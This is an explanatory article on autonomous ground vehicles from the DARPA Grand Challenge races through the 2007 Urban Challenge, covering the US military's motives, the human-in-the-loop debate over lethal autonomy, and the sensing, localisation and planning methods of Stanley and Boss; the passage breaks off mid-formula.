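# Autonomous ground vehicles since the DARPA Grand Challenge and the debate over lethal autonomy

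## Why the US military wanted driverless vehicles

An autonomous ground vehicle is a land vehicle that chooses its own path and speed from sensor data, without a human driver. The best-known early test was the DARPA Grand Challenge, a series of prize races held in 2004, 2005 and 2007 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. The first two races crossed the Mojave Desert, and the third ran through staged traffic on a closed air base. DARPA paid for the races because the armed forces wanted unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), which carry no people. The Army wanted some UGVs to carry guns and missiles, which raised the question of whether a machine may choose and attack a target without a person deciding. The races did not address that question.

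### The military motive

The fullest account of the Army's reasons before the races is the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a readiness study that the Army commissioned. The first reason it gives is to reduce casualties. Robots could haul supplies, clear mines and scout ahead of the troops, jobs that expose soldiers to fire or explosives. Experiments with unmanned minefield breaching went back to the Second World War, and by 2002 the Army was already using adapted commercial machines, under remote control, to clear mines and scout in towns. The second reason is that after the Gulf War of 1991 the Army wanted to trade heavy armour for a lighter force that it could send anywhere quickly. Its plans for equipping that force relied on unmanned vehicles from as early as 2010.

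Remote control could meet only part of this demand. In teleoperation, a person drives a vehicle or fires its weapons from a distance over a radio, satellite or cable link. This keeps the operator of a scout vehicle away from mines, but each vehicle still takes up one soldier, who has to watch the video constantly, and the link must hold throughout. The National Research Council's committee thought it impractical to expect soldiers to steer unmanned vehicles continuously. Autonomy was appealing because one crew could control many vehicles. Researchers at NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, envisaged a single crewed vehicle controlling many autonomous ground and air vehicles on a reconnaissance mission.

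The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made the argument about convoys more pressing. In Breaking Defense's *Budget Cuts Forces Reboot of Army UAS Plan* (2011), a commander named Lynch recalled soldiers who had died under his command. He wanted unmanned vehicles to search roads for buried bombs, and fewer crewed trucks on supply runs. He also wanted unmanned tanks that would copy the movements of crewed ones, which he thought could halve the number of soldiers exposed to combat. Major General Walter Davis also favoured more armed robots, but said the country would first have to address the moral implications of lethal ones.

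### The one-third goal

Congress set a goal in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001, passed in 2000, that one third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Later accounts often describe the goal loosely. The National Research Council described it as a mandate covering one in three future Army combat systems, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave it as 30 percent of all Army vehicles. Because the goal applied to combat vehicles, automating supply convoys would have done little to meet it. The vehicles had to be unmanned but not autonomous, so a teleoperated tank would have counted as well as a self-driving one.

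Congress remained enthusiastic after the first technical disappointments. In 2006 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a clause, reproduced in *Senators Love Robots* (2006), requiring any new crewed weapon programme to certify that an unmanned system could not do the job. The Army nevertheless missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin. Shortly before the deadline, its acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, conceded that the target had been "pretty aggressive" and that meeting it had proved too expensive and too difficult, as reported in Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*.

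### What earlier research had achieved

DARPA had by then funded about two decades of work on outdoor driving. Its eight-wheeled Autonomous Land Vehicle carried a colour camera and a laser scanner, an early form of lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. It followed a road for one kilometre at 3 km/h in 1985 and reached 20 km/h in 1987. In August 1987 it also became the first robotic vehicle to cross open country using only sensor data. In about a year of off-road trials, it completed about three quarters of its runs at up to 5 km/h. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h.

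Engineers had been tuning their software by hand for each kind of road surface and light. At Carnegie Mellon University, home of the Navlab series of test vehicles, Dean Pomerleau instead built ALVINN, a neural network (a program that adjusts itself to fit examples) that learned from a person's driving. By 1991 it was steering at more than 80 km/h. The military's Demo II programme (1992 to 1998) then used networks of this kind on dirt roads and fitted Humvees with paired cameras, which gauge depth from the difference between two views. Its successor, Demo III, built small experimental vehicles for scouting. Jeffrey Jaczkowski, an engineer on Demo III, told AFCEA, a military electronics association, that the programme's main aim was to advance autonomous mobility.

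Off the road, these vehicles still had trouble recognizing what lay ahead. According to the National Research Council, the Demo II system could detect an isolated obstacle 40 centimetres high from about ten metres away, but could not reliably detect anything under 20 centimetres. It judged obstacles by shape alone, so it treated a clump of grass that the vehicle could have flattened the same way as a rock. Ditches remained a problem because a low camera shows little of a hole until the vehicle is close to it. Nobody had shown that the system could detect a wire fence, and nearly all the testing took place by day in good weather.

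The speeds are somewhat suspect because the organisers of these demonstrations had picked routes and obstacles that the sensors could handle. The committee warned that the results did not reflect how the vehicles would perform on unknown ground. Trials that the Army Research Laboratory ran with experimental vehicles in 2002 and 2003 provided somewhat stronger evidence. According to the Pentagon's *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, the vehicles crossed desert and snow-covered courses, but by day they travelled cross-country at a quarter of the speed of crewed vehicles, and a person had to step in about every two kilometres, or every 20 minutes. A soldier who must be ready to take over that often cannot look after many robots at once.

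### Why a prize, and by what authority

Research contracts had produced demonstrations that did not settle which methods worked. The National Research Council found no agreed measures of performance for perception software and no procedure for comparing algorithms. It also described a small industry with few robotics experts, where competition for a limited number of contracts might discourage the sharing of results. A race addresses several of these problems. Every entrant faces the same ground, the sponsor rather than the builder selects it, and distance covered gives a crude common measure. The sponsor pays prize money only for success. A race also lets outsiders try methods that a contract reviewer might reject as too risky, which is the usual argument for DARPA's prize competitions.

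DARPA's legal power to hold a prize competition came from an earlier statute than the one-third goal. Congress enacted the original version in October 1999, and it is now in the U.S. Code under the title *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*. The original version let DARPA's director award cash prizes for research and prototypes with potential military uses, through an open and widely advertised competition. It did not single out vehicles. It capped the total for all prizes at $10 million a year. Any competition that paid more than $1 million in cash needed an under secretary's approval, and DARPA set its first prize at exactly $1 million.

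Congress first granted the power only until the end of September 2003, some five months before the first race, so the races depended on its renewal. In December 2002 Congress extended the deadline to 2007. In October 2006 it extended the deadline again, to 2010, and moved the power from DARPA's director to the Pentagon's director of research and engineering and the acquisition chiefs of the services. The third race, in November 2007, took place under the new arrangement.

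### Who drives, and who decides to fire

The races tested driving, which is only part of operating an armed vehicle. Suppose a vehicle carries a remote weapon station, a powered gun mount with cameras that a person can aim and fire from elsewhere. The vehicle is ordered to a ridge, and at the top its camera picks up a human figure some way off.

Under full teleoperation, a soldier at a screen steers the vehicle up the slope, notices the figure, works out who it might be, and decides whether to fire. With autonomous driving, software finds a route up the slope, avoids the boulders and stops at the crest, but the soldier still has to notice the figure, work out who it might be and decide whether to fire. Many vehicles fall somewhere between the two. They find their own way to a point the controller has marked and alert the controller when they get stuck.

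A vehicle can drive itself well without being able to select a target, and a soldier could steer a vehicle by radio, then switch on a turret that selects targets by itself. To drive safely, software must estimate whether the vehicle can cross a patch of ground, and it can treat a person and a tree stump alike as things to avoid. To fire lawfully, someone or something must know who the person is and what that person is doing. In its study, the National Research Council treated weapons and other mission equipment as a separate package that others would develop, and it left that package out of its estimates of when UGVs would be ready.

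Suppose the vehicle also carries automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data. The software marks the figure on the ridge as an enemy soldier. What happens next depends on the human's place in the loop, the sequence of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing.

With a human *in* the loop, the gun does not fire until a person approves that specific attack. The soldier looks at the image, may ask for a closer view, and says yes or no. The soldier makes the decision, but bases it on a camera picture and a label the software has already supplied, and a hurried soldier may do little more than accept the label.

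With a human *on* the loop, the vehicle will fire unless the soldier watching it stops it. How much control the soldier has depends on the time between the software labeling a figure as a target and the gun firing. Thirty seconds may be enough to spot that the figure is carrying a shepherd's crook. One second is too short, and so is thirty if the soldier is supervising a dozen other vehicles. If the radio link drops, nobody can intervene, so the weapon becomes unsupervised unless its designers have made the gun lock whenever contact is lost.

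A human *out of* the loop neither approves the attack nor can stop it. The person makes all their decisions earlier, when choosing the ridge, the hours of operation and the kinds of target the software may engage. Perhaps the commander knew that no civilians had used that hillside for months. If a family returned that morning, the commander could not have taken them into account when making those decisions.

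An autonomous weapon system is usually defined as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in 2012. Supervised and unsupervised vehicles both meet it, because both can attack without a human doing anything. A vehicle that must wait for human approval before attacking does not meet it, however well it drives itself.

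In 2002 the Army's advisers had not settled on one of these arrangements. The preface to the National Research Council study said that human operators "may always be needed to make the critical decisions", which suggests a person in the loop. For autonomous vehicles with lethal weapons, the committee asked for "responsible" autonomy and a fail-safe means of interruption, which better fits a person on the loop. The study also described an imagined battle in 2025, in which ten networked robots ambush an enemy force at a mountain pass after "humans and robots made the decision to engage", but the committee did not explain who had final authority.

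### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to the shot whatever the arrangement. Three of its duties, set out in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, recur throughout the debate over armed robots.

*Distinction* requires an attacker to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. On the ridge, the attacker must establish that the figure is neither a shepherd nor a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, since the law also protects such soldiers.

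*Proportionality* forbids attacking a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. If the target is an enemy lookout standing against the wall of an occupied house, someone has to weigh the military advantage of killing the lookout against the likely harm to the people inside.

*Precautions* requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target proves unlawful. A driverless vehicle has no crew to protect, so it may be feasible for it to wait or drive closer for a better look where a frightened soldier would have fired.

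## The desert races of 2004 and 2005

DARPA held the first race on 13 March 2004. The course ran 142 miles through the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, and the fastest vehicle to finish in under ten hours would win $1 million. Nobody could ride in a vehicle or steer it by radio. DARPA wanted vehicles that could average at least 15 to 20 mph, the slowest speed it considered useful to the armed forces.

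No vehicle came close to finishing the 2004 race. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) records what happened to each of the fifteen that qualified. Two teams withdrew before the start. Four vehicles never left the starting area, where one locked its brakes, one circled the wrong way and two hit walls. Another rolled over at its first right-angle turn. TerraMax, a heavy truck made by Oshkosh, backed away from roadside bushes several times and got no farther than mile 1.2. The Golem Group's vehicle stopped on a steep hill at mile 5.2, in gear and with its engine running, but without enough throttle to continue.

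Sandstorm, the entry of Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, went farthest. At mile 7.4, on mountain switchbacks, it veered off course onto a low bank of earth and got stuck. It had taken a hairpin turn slightly too fast, according to a *Scientific American* passage that DARPA (2006) quoted to Congress. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Stanley*, their paper on the winner of the second race, that no vehicle in 2004 got past 5 percent of the course, though Sandstorm's distance works out at 5.2 percent.

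DARPA doubled the prize and held the second race on 8 October 2005, on a course of about 132 miles that began and ended at Primm. Of the 195 teams that applied, 23 started and five finished. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse* (2005) lists the times DARPA announced for the four vehicles that finished within the ten-hour limit. The average speeds come from DARPA's report to Congress.

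| Vehicle | Entrant | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | Stanford University | 6 h 53 min 58 s | 19.1 mph |
| Sandstorm | Carnegie Mellon, Red Team | 7 h 4 min 50 s | 18.6 mph |
| H1ghlander | Carnegie Mellon, Red Team Too | 7 h 14 min 0 s | 18.2 mph |
| KAT-5 | Gray Team | 7 h 30 min 16 s | 17.5 mph |
| TerraMax | Oshkosh Truck | over the limit | 10.2 mph |

The report to Congress gives Stanley's time as 50 seconds shorter, which does not affect the finishing order. DARPA stopped TerraMax at sunset, about 80 miles into the route, so that the crew following it would not have to drive in the dark. The truck sat in the desert overnight with its engine running and finished the next day.

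By DARPA's count, all but one of the 23 vehicles beat Sandstorm's distance of the year before. The improvement was real, but the two courses also had their difficult sections in different places. In 2004 the vehicles reached the climb over Daggett Ridge within the first seven miles. The 2005 route began on a dry lake bed and ended with its worst stretch, Beer Bottle Pass, a steep and narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side. A vehicle of the same quality would therefore have travelled farther in 2005 before meeting anything that could stop it. This difference cannot explain the five finishes, because those vehicles all got down the pass.

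### What the route file gave away

Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a computer file describing the course. It listed 2,935 waypoints by longitude and latitude, about one every 72 metres, with the width of the permitted corridor and a speed limit for each stretch. The corridor was 3 to 30 metres wide, mostly matching the width of the road, and the speed limits ranged from 5 to 50 mph.

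DARPA's file specified the route, so the vehicles did not have to do what roboticists call global planning, such as deciding which valley to follow and which track leads out of it. Thrun and colleagues concluded that the race was mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed. DARPA had also largely decided how fast the vehicles should drive by setting speed limits. It estimated that a vehicle driving exactly at those limits would need about six hours, and Stanley took less than an hour longer. For 68.2 percent of the distance, the speed limits and a cap on cornering, both worked out before the start, determined Stanley's speed.

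Following the file blindly would still have failed, so a vehicle had to use it as a rough guide and find the actual road with its own sensors. In Beer Bottle Pass, the berm on the left reached well into the corridor, and Stanley drove on average 66 cm to the right of the centre line. Stanley's builders suspected that driving 66 cm further left would have been fatal in many places. Satellite positioning was also imprecise, and for 4.7 percent of the race the receiver reported an error of 60 cm or more.

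DARPA told Congress that the finishers had conclusively shown autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily relevant distances and speeds. The evidence supports this only for terrain that has already been surveyed and a route that has already been chosen. It therefore applies much better to a supply run on a known road, which DARPA said the course represented, than to a scout vehicle.

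### How Stanley estimated its position

Stanley was a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with electronic control of the steering, throttle and brakes. Its builders kept the vehicle close to standard because DARPA had told entrants that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could cover the course. They put their effort into the software, about thirty programs running in parallel that turned sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands.

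Everything else depended on the vehicle's pose, its position and orientation. Stanley's software estimated the pose 100 times a second with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements. The filter first predicts the current pose from the previous one and a model of how the vehicle moves. It then compares the prediction with the latest sensor readings and shifts the estimate part of the way toward them. The size of the shift depends on how uncertain the prediction and the readings are.

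Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 20 cm, the satellite reading has one of 60 cm, and they differ by one metre. The filter squares the standard deviations, giving 0.04 and 0.36 square metres, and moves the estimate from the prediction towards the reading by 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.36), or one tenth, of the difference. The new estimate is therefore 10 cm from the prediction and 90 cm from the satellite reading.

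Stanley's version tracked fifteen quantities: three each for position, velocity and orientation, and six for the slowly drifting errors of its accelerometers and gyroscopes. The readings came from a satellite receiver, a satellite compass, those motion sensors and the wheels. While the satellite signal lasted, the model allowed for movement in any direction, since a car on loose gravel often slides sideways. This model did badly without the signal, so during outages the software switched to a stricter one in which the vehicle could move only where it pointed, and measured distance from wheel rotation. It also cut the top speed to 10 mph. In a test on a paved loop, the estimated position was off by only 1.7 metres after 1.3 km without satellites.

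### Lasers and phantom obstacles

Five laser range finders on the roof pointed forward at slightly different downward angles. Each swept a line across the ground ahead, and the car's motion carried the line along the road. Each laser made 75 sweeps a second and measured 181 distances per sweep, so the five produced about 68,000 readings a second. The software used the car's estimated position and orientation to turn each reading into a three-dimensional point, then sorted the points into a grid over the ground.

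The basic obstacle test marked a grid cell as occupied if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, for example 15 cm. It marked a cell as drivable if the cell held readings but no such pair, and left cells with no readings as unknown.

This test failed badly on a moving car because the two points usually came from different moments. Suppose one laser crosses a patch of flat road 30 metres ahead while the pose estimate is exact, and another crosses the same patch a little later, when the estimate of the car's pitch is wrong by half a degree. The second point appears too high or too low by 30 × tan(0.5°), or about 26 cm, so the map shows a step well over the 15 cm threshold. An error of 0.29 degrees would be enough to exceed the threshold. On a set of test data, the simple method labelled 12.6 percent of ground known to be drivable as obstacle, and some of these false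 obstacles were large enough to make Stanley drive off the road.

Equipment that measured pose precisely enough to prevent this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, more than the team would spend. Raising the threshold to 30 cm would have removed many phantoms, but the vehicle would also have missed any real rock 25 cm high. The team found another solution when it plotted the false height differences against the time between the two readings. Points measured at nearly the same time agreed well. The large errors came from pairs measured further apart in time, because the error in the pose estimate drifted.

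The improved test therefore treated each height difference as uncertain, with a variance proportional to the time between readings. It marked an obstacle only if the probability that the true difference exceeded the threshold was high enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 3 cm for readings 0.1 seconds apart. For readings 0.9 seconds apart, the variance is nine times as large, so the standard deviation is 9 cm. A measured step of 20 cm then has about a 95 percent chance of truly exceeding a 15 cm threshold in the first case, but only about 71 percent in the second. If the required probability is 90 percent, the test marks only the first as an obstacle.

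The team tuned the method's threshold, required probability and rate of drift using a person's driving, an idea it traced to Pomerleau's earlier work at Carnegie Mellon. A driver kept to ground free of obstacles, and the software labeled every cell the car had passed over as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacle. A program then changed one value at a time, kept any change that made the map agree better with these labels, and halved its step size when no change helped.

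On separate test data, the probabilistic test and the tuning together cut the share of drivable ground falsely marked as obstacle from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent. The share of the roadside strips marked as obstacle fell only from 22.6 to 22.0 percent, which suggests that the improvement did not come from ignoring real obstacles. This evidence is indirect because most of the ground in those strips was flat and drivable, and the percentages do not measure what fraction of actual rocks and posts the software caught.

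### Seeing far enough to drive fast

The lasers could reliably detect obstacles out to about 22 metres, and this limited Stanley's speed. A vehicle that must be able to stop for whatever it sees needs room for two things: the distance it covers before the brakes bite, and the distance it covers while braking. If *u* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration, the total is

*d* = *ut* + *u*² / 2*a*.

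A car that starts braking after a delay of 0.3 seconds and slows at 4 m/s² travels 3.4 metres before braking from 25 mph (11.2 m/s) and 15.6 metres while braking, or 19 metres in all. The delay and braking rate are plausible for a loose surface but were not measured on Stanley. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), the car travels 4.7 metres before braking and 30.6 metres while braking, or 35 metres in all. A 40 percent increase in speed nearly doubles the stopping distance because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. With 22 metres of warning, the fastest safe speed is about 27 mph. Thrun and colleagues limited Stanley to 25 mph when it drove on lasers alone, but they had estimated from the 2004 course that it would need to reach 35 mph.

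Stanley's roof also carried radar that could detect large objects up to 200 metres away. It worked well in testing, but at the qualifying event its connecting software repeatedly caused trouble and sometimes stalled the computer. The team decided that large obstacles in the fast sections were too rare to justify the risk and did not use the radar in the race.

A colour camera supplied the extra range. Recognizing a desert road in an image is hard because the road's colour changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens. Stanley's lasers had already established which ground close to the car was drivable, so its software did not need a general description of roads. It took an area roughly 10 to 20 metres ahead that the laser map showed to be clear, found the same area in the camera image, and used those pixels as examples of what the road looked like at that moment. It then searched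 the rest of the image for similar colours. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because one sensor provides the training labels for another, so nobody has to label images by hand.

The software stored the road's appearance as a small set of colour clusters, each with an average colour, a spread and a pixel count. For each new image, it grouped the example pixels into clusters and compared them with the stored ones. If a new cluster was close to a stored one, the software averaged the two, weighted by their counts. A stored colour based on 9,000 pixels would shift only a tenth of the way toward a new one based on 1,000, so the stored colours followed gradual changes in light without sudden jumps. If no stored cluster was close, the software added the new one and, when memory was full, dropped the stored cluster with the fewest pixels. The counts also shrank steadily, so old colours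 lost influence. When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass at the qualifying event, the software adapted in less than a second.

The same episode shows why the team let the camera control only the car's speed, not its steering. The software classed the grass as undrivable until the car reached it, although it was safe to cross. If the camera found no drivable corridor out to 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and relied on the lasers. On the assumptions above, slowing from 35 to 25 mph takes about 20 metres, which leaves just enough room for the 19 metres needed to stop.

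In tests on the 2004 course, the camera software correctly recognized about 90 percent of drivable ground on flat roads at 10 to 20 metres, but only 69 percent beyond 50 metres. On mountain roads the rate fell from 88 to 55 percent over the same ranges. Missing a piece of good road only slows the car unnecessarily. Mistaking bad ground for road is more serious, because a car still travelling at 35 mph when the lasers detect the obstacle cannot stop within 22 metres and has to swerve. The software made that mistake on 3.7 percent of the flat-road data and 2.6 percent of the mountain data.

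Stanley's camera may have decided the race. Thrun and colleagues estimated that Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes if its speed had been capped at 25 mph, almost exactly Sandstorm's time.

### Choosing a path and steering along it

Before the race, a program smoothed the jagged line of waypoints into a curve that stayed inside the corridor. Smoothing the whole course took about 20 seconds on a laptop. The program also capped the speed in bends to keep sideways acceleration below 0.75 m/s², which limited the vehicle to about 11 mph on a curve with a 30-metre radius. The low cap left the tyres some grip in reserve for dodging an obstacle in mid-turn.

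During the race, the software described every possible path by its lateral offset, or sideways distance from this curve. Ten times a second it considered a set of manoeuvres that differed in how far and how abruptly they shifted the car left or right. The team called the gentlest shifts nudges and the sharpest ones swerves. A nudge was enough to follow the edge of a road as it drifted sideways, while avoiding a fence post required a swerve and braking. The software threw out any manoeuvre the car could not perform and scored the rest, penalizing paths that ran over obstacles, left the corridor or strayed from the middle of the road. It then picked the path with the lowest total penalty.

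Describing paths this way reduced the search to two numbers, which the team found necessary for the software to keep up with the car. It also made satellite positioning errors less harmful. If the satellite reading put the car a metre too far left, the lasers still showed where the road was, and the planner adjusted the offset.

Stanley favoured the middle of the road because rocks, brush and posts in the desert mostly stand along the edges, so a car that keeps to the centre avoids most of them without having to detect them. The software estimated each edge of the road from the laser map with a simple Kalman filter, which smoothed over gaps and isolated bushes. The planner also treated unknown cells as drivable so that Stanley would not swerve around puddles, which reflect the laser beam away and leave a hole in the map. As a result, it would also treat a real hazard as open road if the lasers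 failed to register it.

A separate program then kept the car on the chosen path. It set the angle of the front wheels, δ, by the rule

δ = ψ + arctan(*kx* / *u*).

Here ψ is the angle between the car's heading and the nearest piece of the path, *x* is the distance of the front wheels from the path, *u* is the speed and *k* is a constant that sets how strongly the steering reacts. The first term points the wheels parallel to the path, and the second then turns them toward the path.

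Suppose *k* is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, parallel to the path but one metre to its right. Then ψ is zero and the wheels turn left by arctan(0.1), about 5.7 degrees. At 5 m/s, the wheels turn 11.3 degrees for the same error, since a slower car can safely turn its wheels more. If the path also bends 3 degrees to the left of the car's heading, the angle at 10 m/s becomes 8.7 degrees. For small errors, the distance to the path shrinks exponentially, to about 37 cm after one second and 14 cm after two. If the error is very large, the arctangent levels off, so the car heads straight for the path and never turns back on itself.

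That calculation assumes tyres that grip perfectly and steering that responds instantly. The team added corrections for steering delay, overshoot at speed and tyre slip. In testing, the car then held its path about as accurately as it could measure its position.

The speed program also slowed the vehicle on rough ground. Shock from a bump rises roughly in proportion to speed, so after a hard jolt the software cut the speed to a level at which the same bump would have been tolerable, then raised it slowly with distance. This couldn't soften the first jolt, but it helped with later ones because ruts tend to come in groups. The team set the tolerable shock and the rate of recovery by matching a person's speed over rugged terrain.

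### Testing, and what went wrong on the day

The team measured progress by the average distance between catastrophic failures, meaning those that forced a human driver to take over. In December 2004 that distance was about one mile, roughly the same as the distance between human interventions in the Army Research Laboratory's trials of 2002 and 2003. By July 2005 it was 20 miles. The team had no catastrophic failures in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event, including a single 200-mile run on a test loop.

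The improvement was large, but driving 418 miles without a failure did not guarantee a finish. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the average distance between them is only 140 miles. A vehicle with that average would complete 132 miles without a failure about 39 percent of the time. At the July average of 20 miles, the chance would have been about one in 700.

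During the race, Stanley's stream of laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds, nearly always between miles 22 and 35. A car at 25 mph covers 12 metres in 1.1 seconds. The stalls gave the laser readings the wrong times, so the software combined them with the wrong poses and put phantom obstacles on the map. Its treatment of pose drift could not correct this kind of error. Four of the stalls caused marked swerves. In one, Stanley drove briefly on top of a berm, and in another it swerved across an empty lake bed. The largest deviation took it 10.7 metres from the centre line.

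Thrun and colleagues wrote that the car was never in danger, because the berm was drivable, and that the main consequence was lost time. That was true where the stalls happened, but a ten-metre swerve beside the drop in Beer Bottle Pass would have ended the car's race, and the team could not control where the data stalled. The fault happened once more, at mile 120, with no visible effect.

Stanley reached 38 mph early on and repeatedly closed to within a few hundred yards of H1ghlander, which had started five minutes earlier. DARPA twice paused Stanley to keep them apart. At mile 101.5 officials stopped H1ghlander instead, and Stanley drove past it.

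### Carnegie Mellon's planned routes

The two Carnegie Mellon vehicles relied much more than Stanford's on work done before the start. For the 2004 race, the Red Team had built a map of about 50,000 square miles around the corridor. An automated planner and a group of human experts used the map to work out a safe route. Stanford's program smoothed the route file and added nothing to it from maps or photographs.

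*Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* (Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues, 2005) describes how the team prepared a separate route for each vehicle for the 2005 race. They detailed the path, set speeds along it, drew on knowledge of the terrain and verified the result. *Navigation Regimes for Off-Road Autonomy* (2005), by Urmson, a co-author of that paper, analyses how a vehicle's speed depends on its sensor range and the resolution of its initial map. The stopping-distance calculation shows why the two are linked. A car that sees only 22 metres ahead cannot brake for a bend until the bend comes into view, but if the plan already contains the bend, the car can slow down in good time. The map cannot help with obstacles that appeared after it was made, such as a newly fallen rock.

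The results do not show which approach was better. Watzman, in Carnegie Mellon's own account, reported that Sandstorm finished the 132 miles in 7 hours, 4 minutes and 50 seconds, eleven minutes behind Stanley. The vehicles also differed in their sensors, software and mechanical condition, and each ran once. Sandstorm finished with advance planning, and Stanley showed that a team could win without it if the sponsor supplied the corridor. The difference in planning matters more to an army than the eleven-minute gap, because detailed planning needs recent imagery and people with time to study it, which a unit moving through contested territory may not have.

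DARPA described the event as largely a software race and said that every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing, but hardware problems still stopped some of them. One of Virginia Tech's two entries dropped out at mile 39 when a steep hill tilted the oil in its generator, a sensor registered a low level, and the computers lost power.

### The limits its builders admitted

Thrun and colleagues thought the most important limit was that nothing on the course moved. When one vehicle caught another, DARPA paused the slower one so that the faster one could treat it as a stationary obstacle. Stanley's camera software detected H1ghlander as such an obstacle at 40 metres, about twice the range of the lasers. Stanley could not have driven in traffic, which was the subject of DARPA's next race, the 2007 Urban Challenge. DARPA also told Congress that future missions would need vehicles that could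 work close to soldiers, both on foot and in vehicles, in places such as towns. Stanley's map had no separate label for people, so its software could not have distinguished a soldier from other obstacles.

Even among stationary obstacles, the software could handle only some kinds. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that it could not distinguish tall grass from rocks, the same weakness the National Research Council had found in the Army's Demo II vehicles. This mattered little for Stanley on desert roads with little vegetation, but in a meadow it would have made most of the ground look impassable. Later researchers worked on this problem using terrain models learned from driving experience.

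## The Urban Challenge of 2007

DARPA held its third race, the Urban Challenge, on 3 November 2007 at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. The base's empty housing area served as a mock town. Each vehicle had to complete three missions there, about 85 km (53 miles) of driving in all, while obeying California's traffic rules. Eleven robots shared the streets with one another and with about 50 cars driven by people. They had to wait their turn at stop signs, merge into moving traffic, pass stalled cars, park, and turn around when a road was blocked.

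DARPA gave each team two files. The road network file was a street map with the satellite coordinates of lanes, intersections and parking spaces. The mission file, which teams received on race day, listed the checkpoints the vehicle had to cross. The vehicle chose the streets between them, whereas the 2005 route file had fixed the whole route. Accounts differ on when teams got the map. DARPA's own account, *The DARPA Urban Challenge*, gives 1 November, while *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) gives 24 hours before the race.

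*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008), a paper on the winning vehicle, reports that 89 teams registered. DARPA tested 53 of them on simple traffic problems, invited 36 to a qualifying event in Victorville and let 11 into the final. Many vehicles struggled most on the qualifying course that required them to merge into and turn across dense traffic.

Six of the eleven finalists finished. Boss, built by Carnegie Mellon University with General Motors and other companies, won in 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds. Stanford's Junior took 4 hours, 29 minutes and 28 seconds, and Virginia Tech's Odin finished about 26 minutes behind Boss. The vehicles from MIT, Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania needed minor human help to finish.

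Boss finished ahead of Junior but drove only slightly faster, averaging 14.0 mph while running, compared with Junior's 13.7 mph. In *Junior*, Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues give the car's running time as 4 hours and 5 minutes. They do not itemise the 24 minutes between that figure and DARPA's longer official time.

### How Boss found its place on the road

Boss was a Chevrolet Tahoe with lidar, radar and cameras. Its builders relied mainly on lidar and radar because they thought direct measurements of distance and speed would matter more in traffic than camera images, which are richer but harder to interpret. A spinning lidar on the roof covered all directions out to 70 metres. Other sensors had a longer range, but most covered only a narrow angle. The team therefore mounted a long-range radar and lidar in a swivelling pod above each front door to scan side streets before Boss pulled out.

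Satellite positioning alone could not keep Boss in its lane. With correction signals it was accurate to about 10 cm, but even a little overhanging foliage could interrupt those signals, and the receiver then needed about half an hour to recover them. Boss used downward-pointing lasers to find the painted lane lines, which are brighter than the surrounding road, and compared their positions with the map. For example, if a line is two metres from the lane's centre on the map but the lasers place it 2.6 metres away, the position estimate is off by 0.6 metres, and the software corrects part of that error.

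In one test the team covered Boss's satellite antennas with aluminium caps. Boss stayed in its lane for more than 5.7 km, although its uncorrected position estimate drifted by up to 2.5 metres. During the race the correction to this estimate exceeded half a metre for more than 16 minutes. Urmson and colleagues thought that without the correction Boss would probably have spent a significant amount of time off the road or in the wrong lane.

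### How Boss tracked other vehicles

Boss's software grouped the sensor readings into objects and estimated each one's position and speed. It modelled an object as a box that steers like a car if the readings showed its shape, and as a moving point otherwise. It predicted that a vehicle on a road would follow its lane, and where a driver could choose between lanes, it kept a separate prediction for each choice. In parking areas, which have no lanes, it predicted that an object would continue its current motion.

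The software also labelled objects that had moved recently, so that a car stopped in a queue would still count as a car. An object received this label after moving for about 0.4 seconds and lost it only after standing still for about ten seconds. Boss had no other way to recognise vehicles, so it treated anything in a lane or parking area that had recently moved as one, whatever it looked like. As a result, Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car while it tried to tell them apart.

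### Three layers of planning

Boss's planning software had three layers. The mission planner chose the streets, the behavioural layer chose manoeuvres such as changing lanes or crossing an intersection, and the motion planner chose the exact path and speed.

The mission planner turned the road map into a network of points joined by stretches of lane. It gave each stretch a penalty based on its length, the time needed to drive it and the complexity of the surroundings. The planner calculated the route with the lowest total penalty from every point to the next checkpoint, so if Boss missed a turn, the best route from its new position was already available.

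When Boss found a road blocked, the planner added a penalty to the cost of that road and looked for a way round. The blockage might clear, so the penalty shrank with time:

*c* = *p* × 2^(−*a*/*h*).

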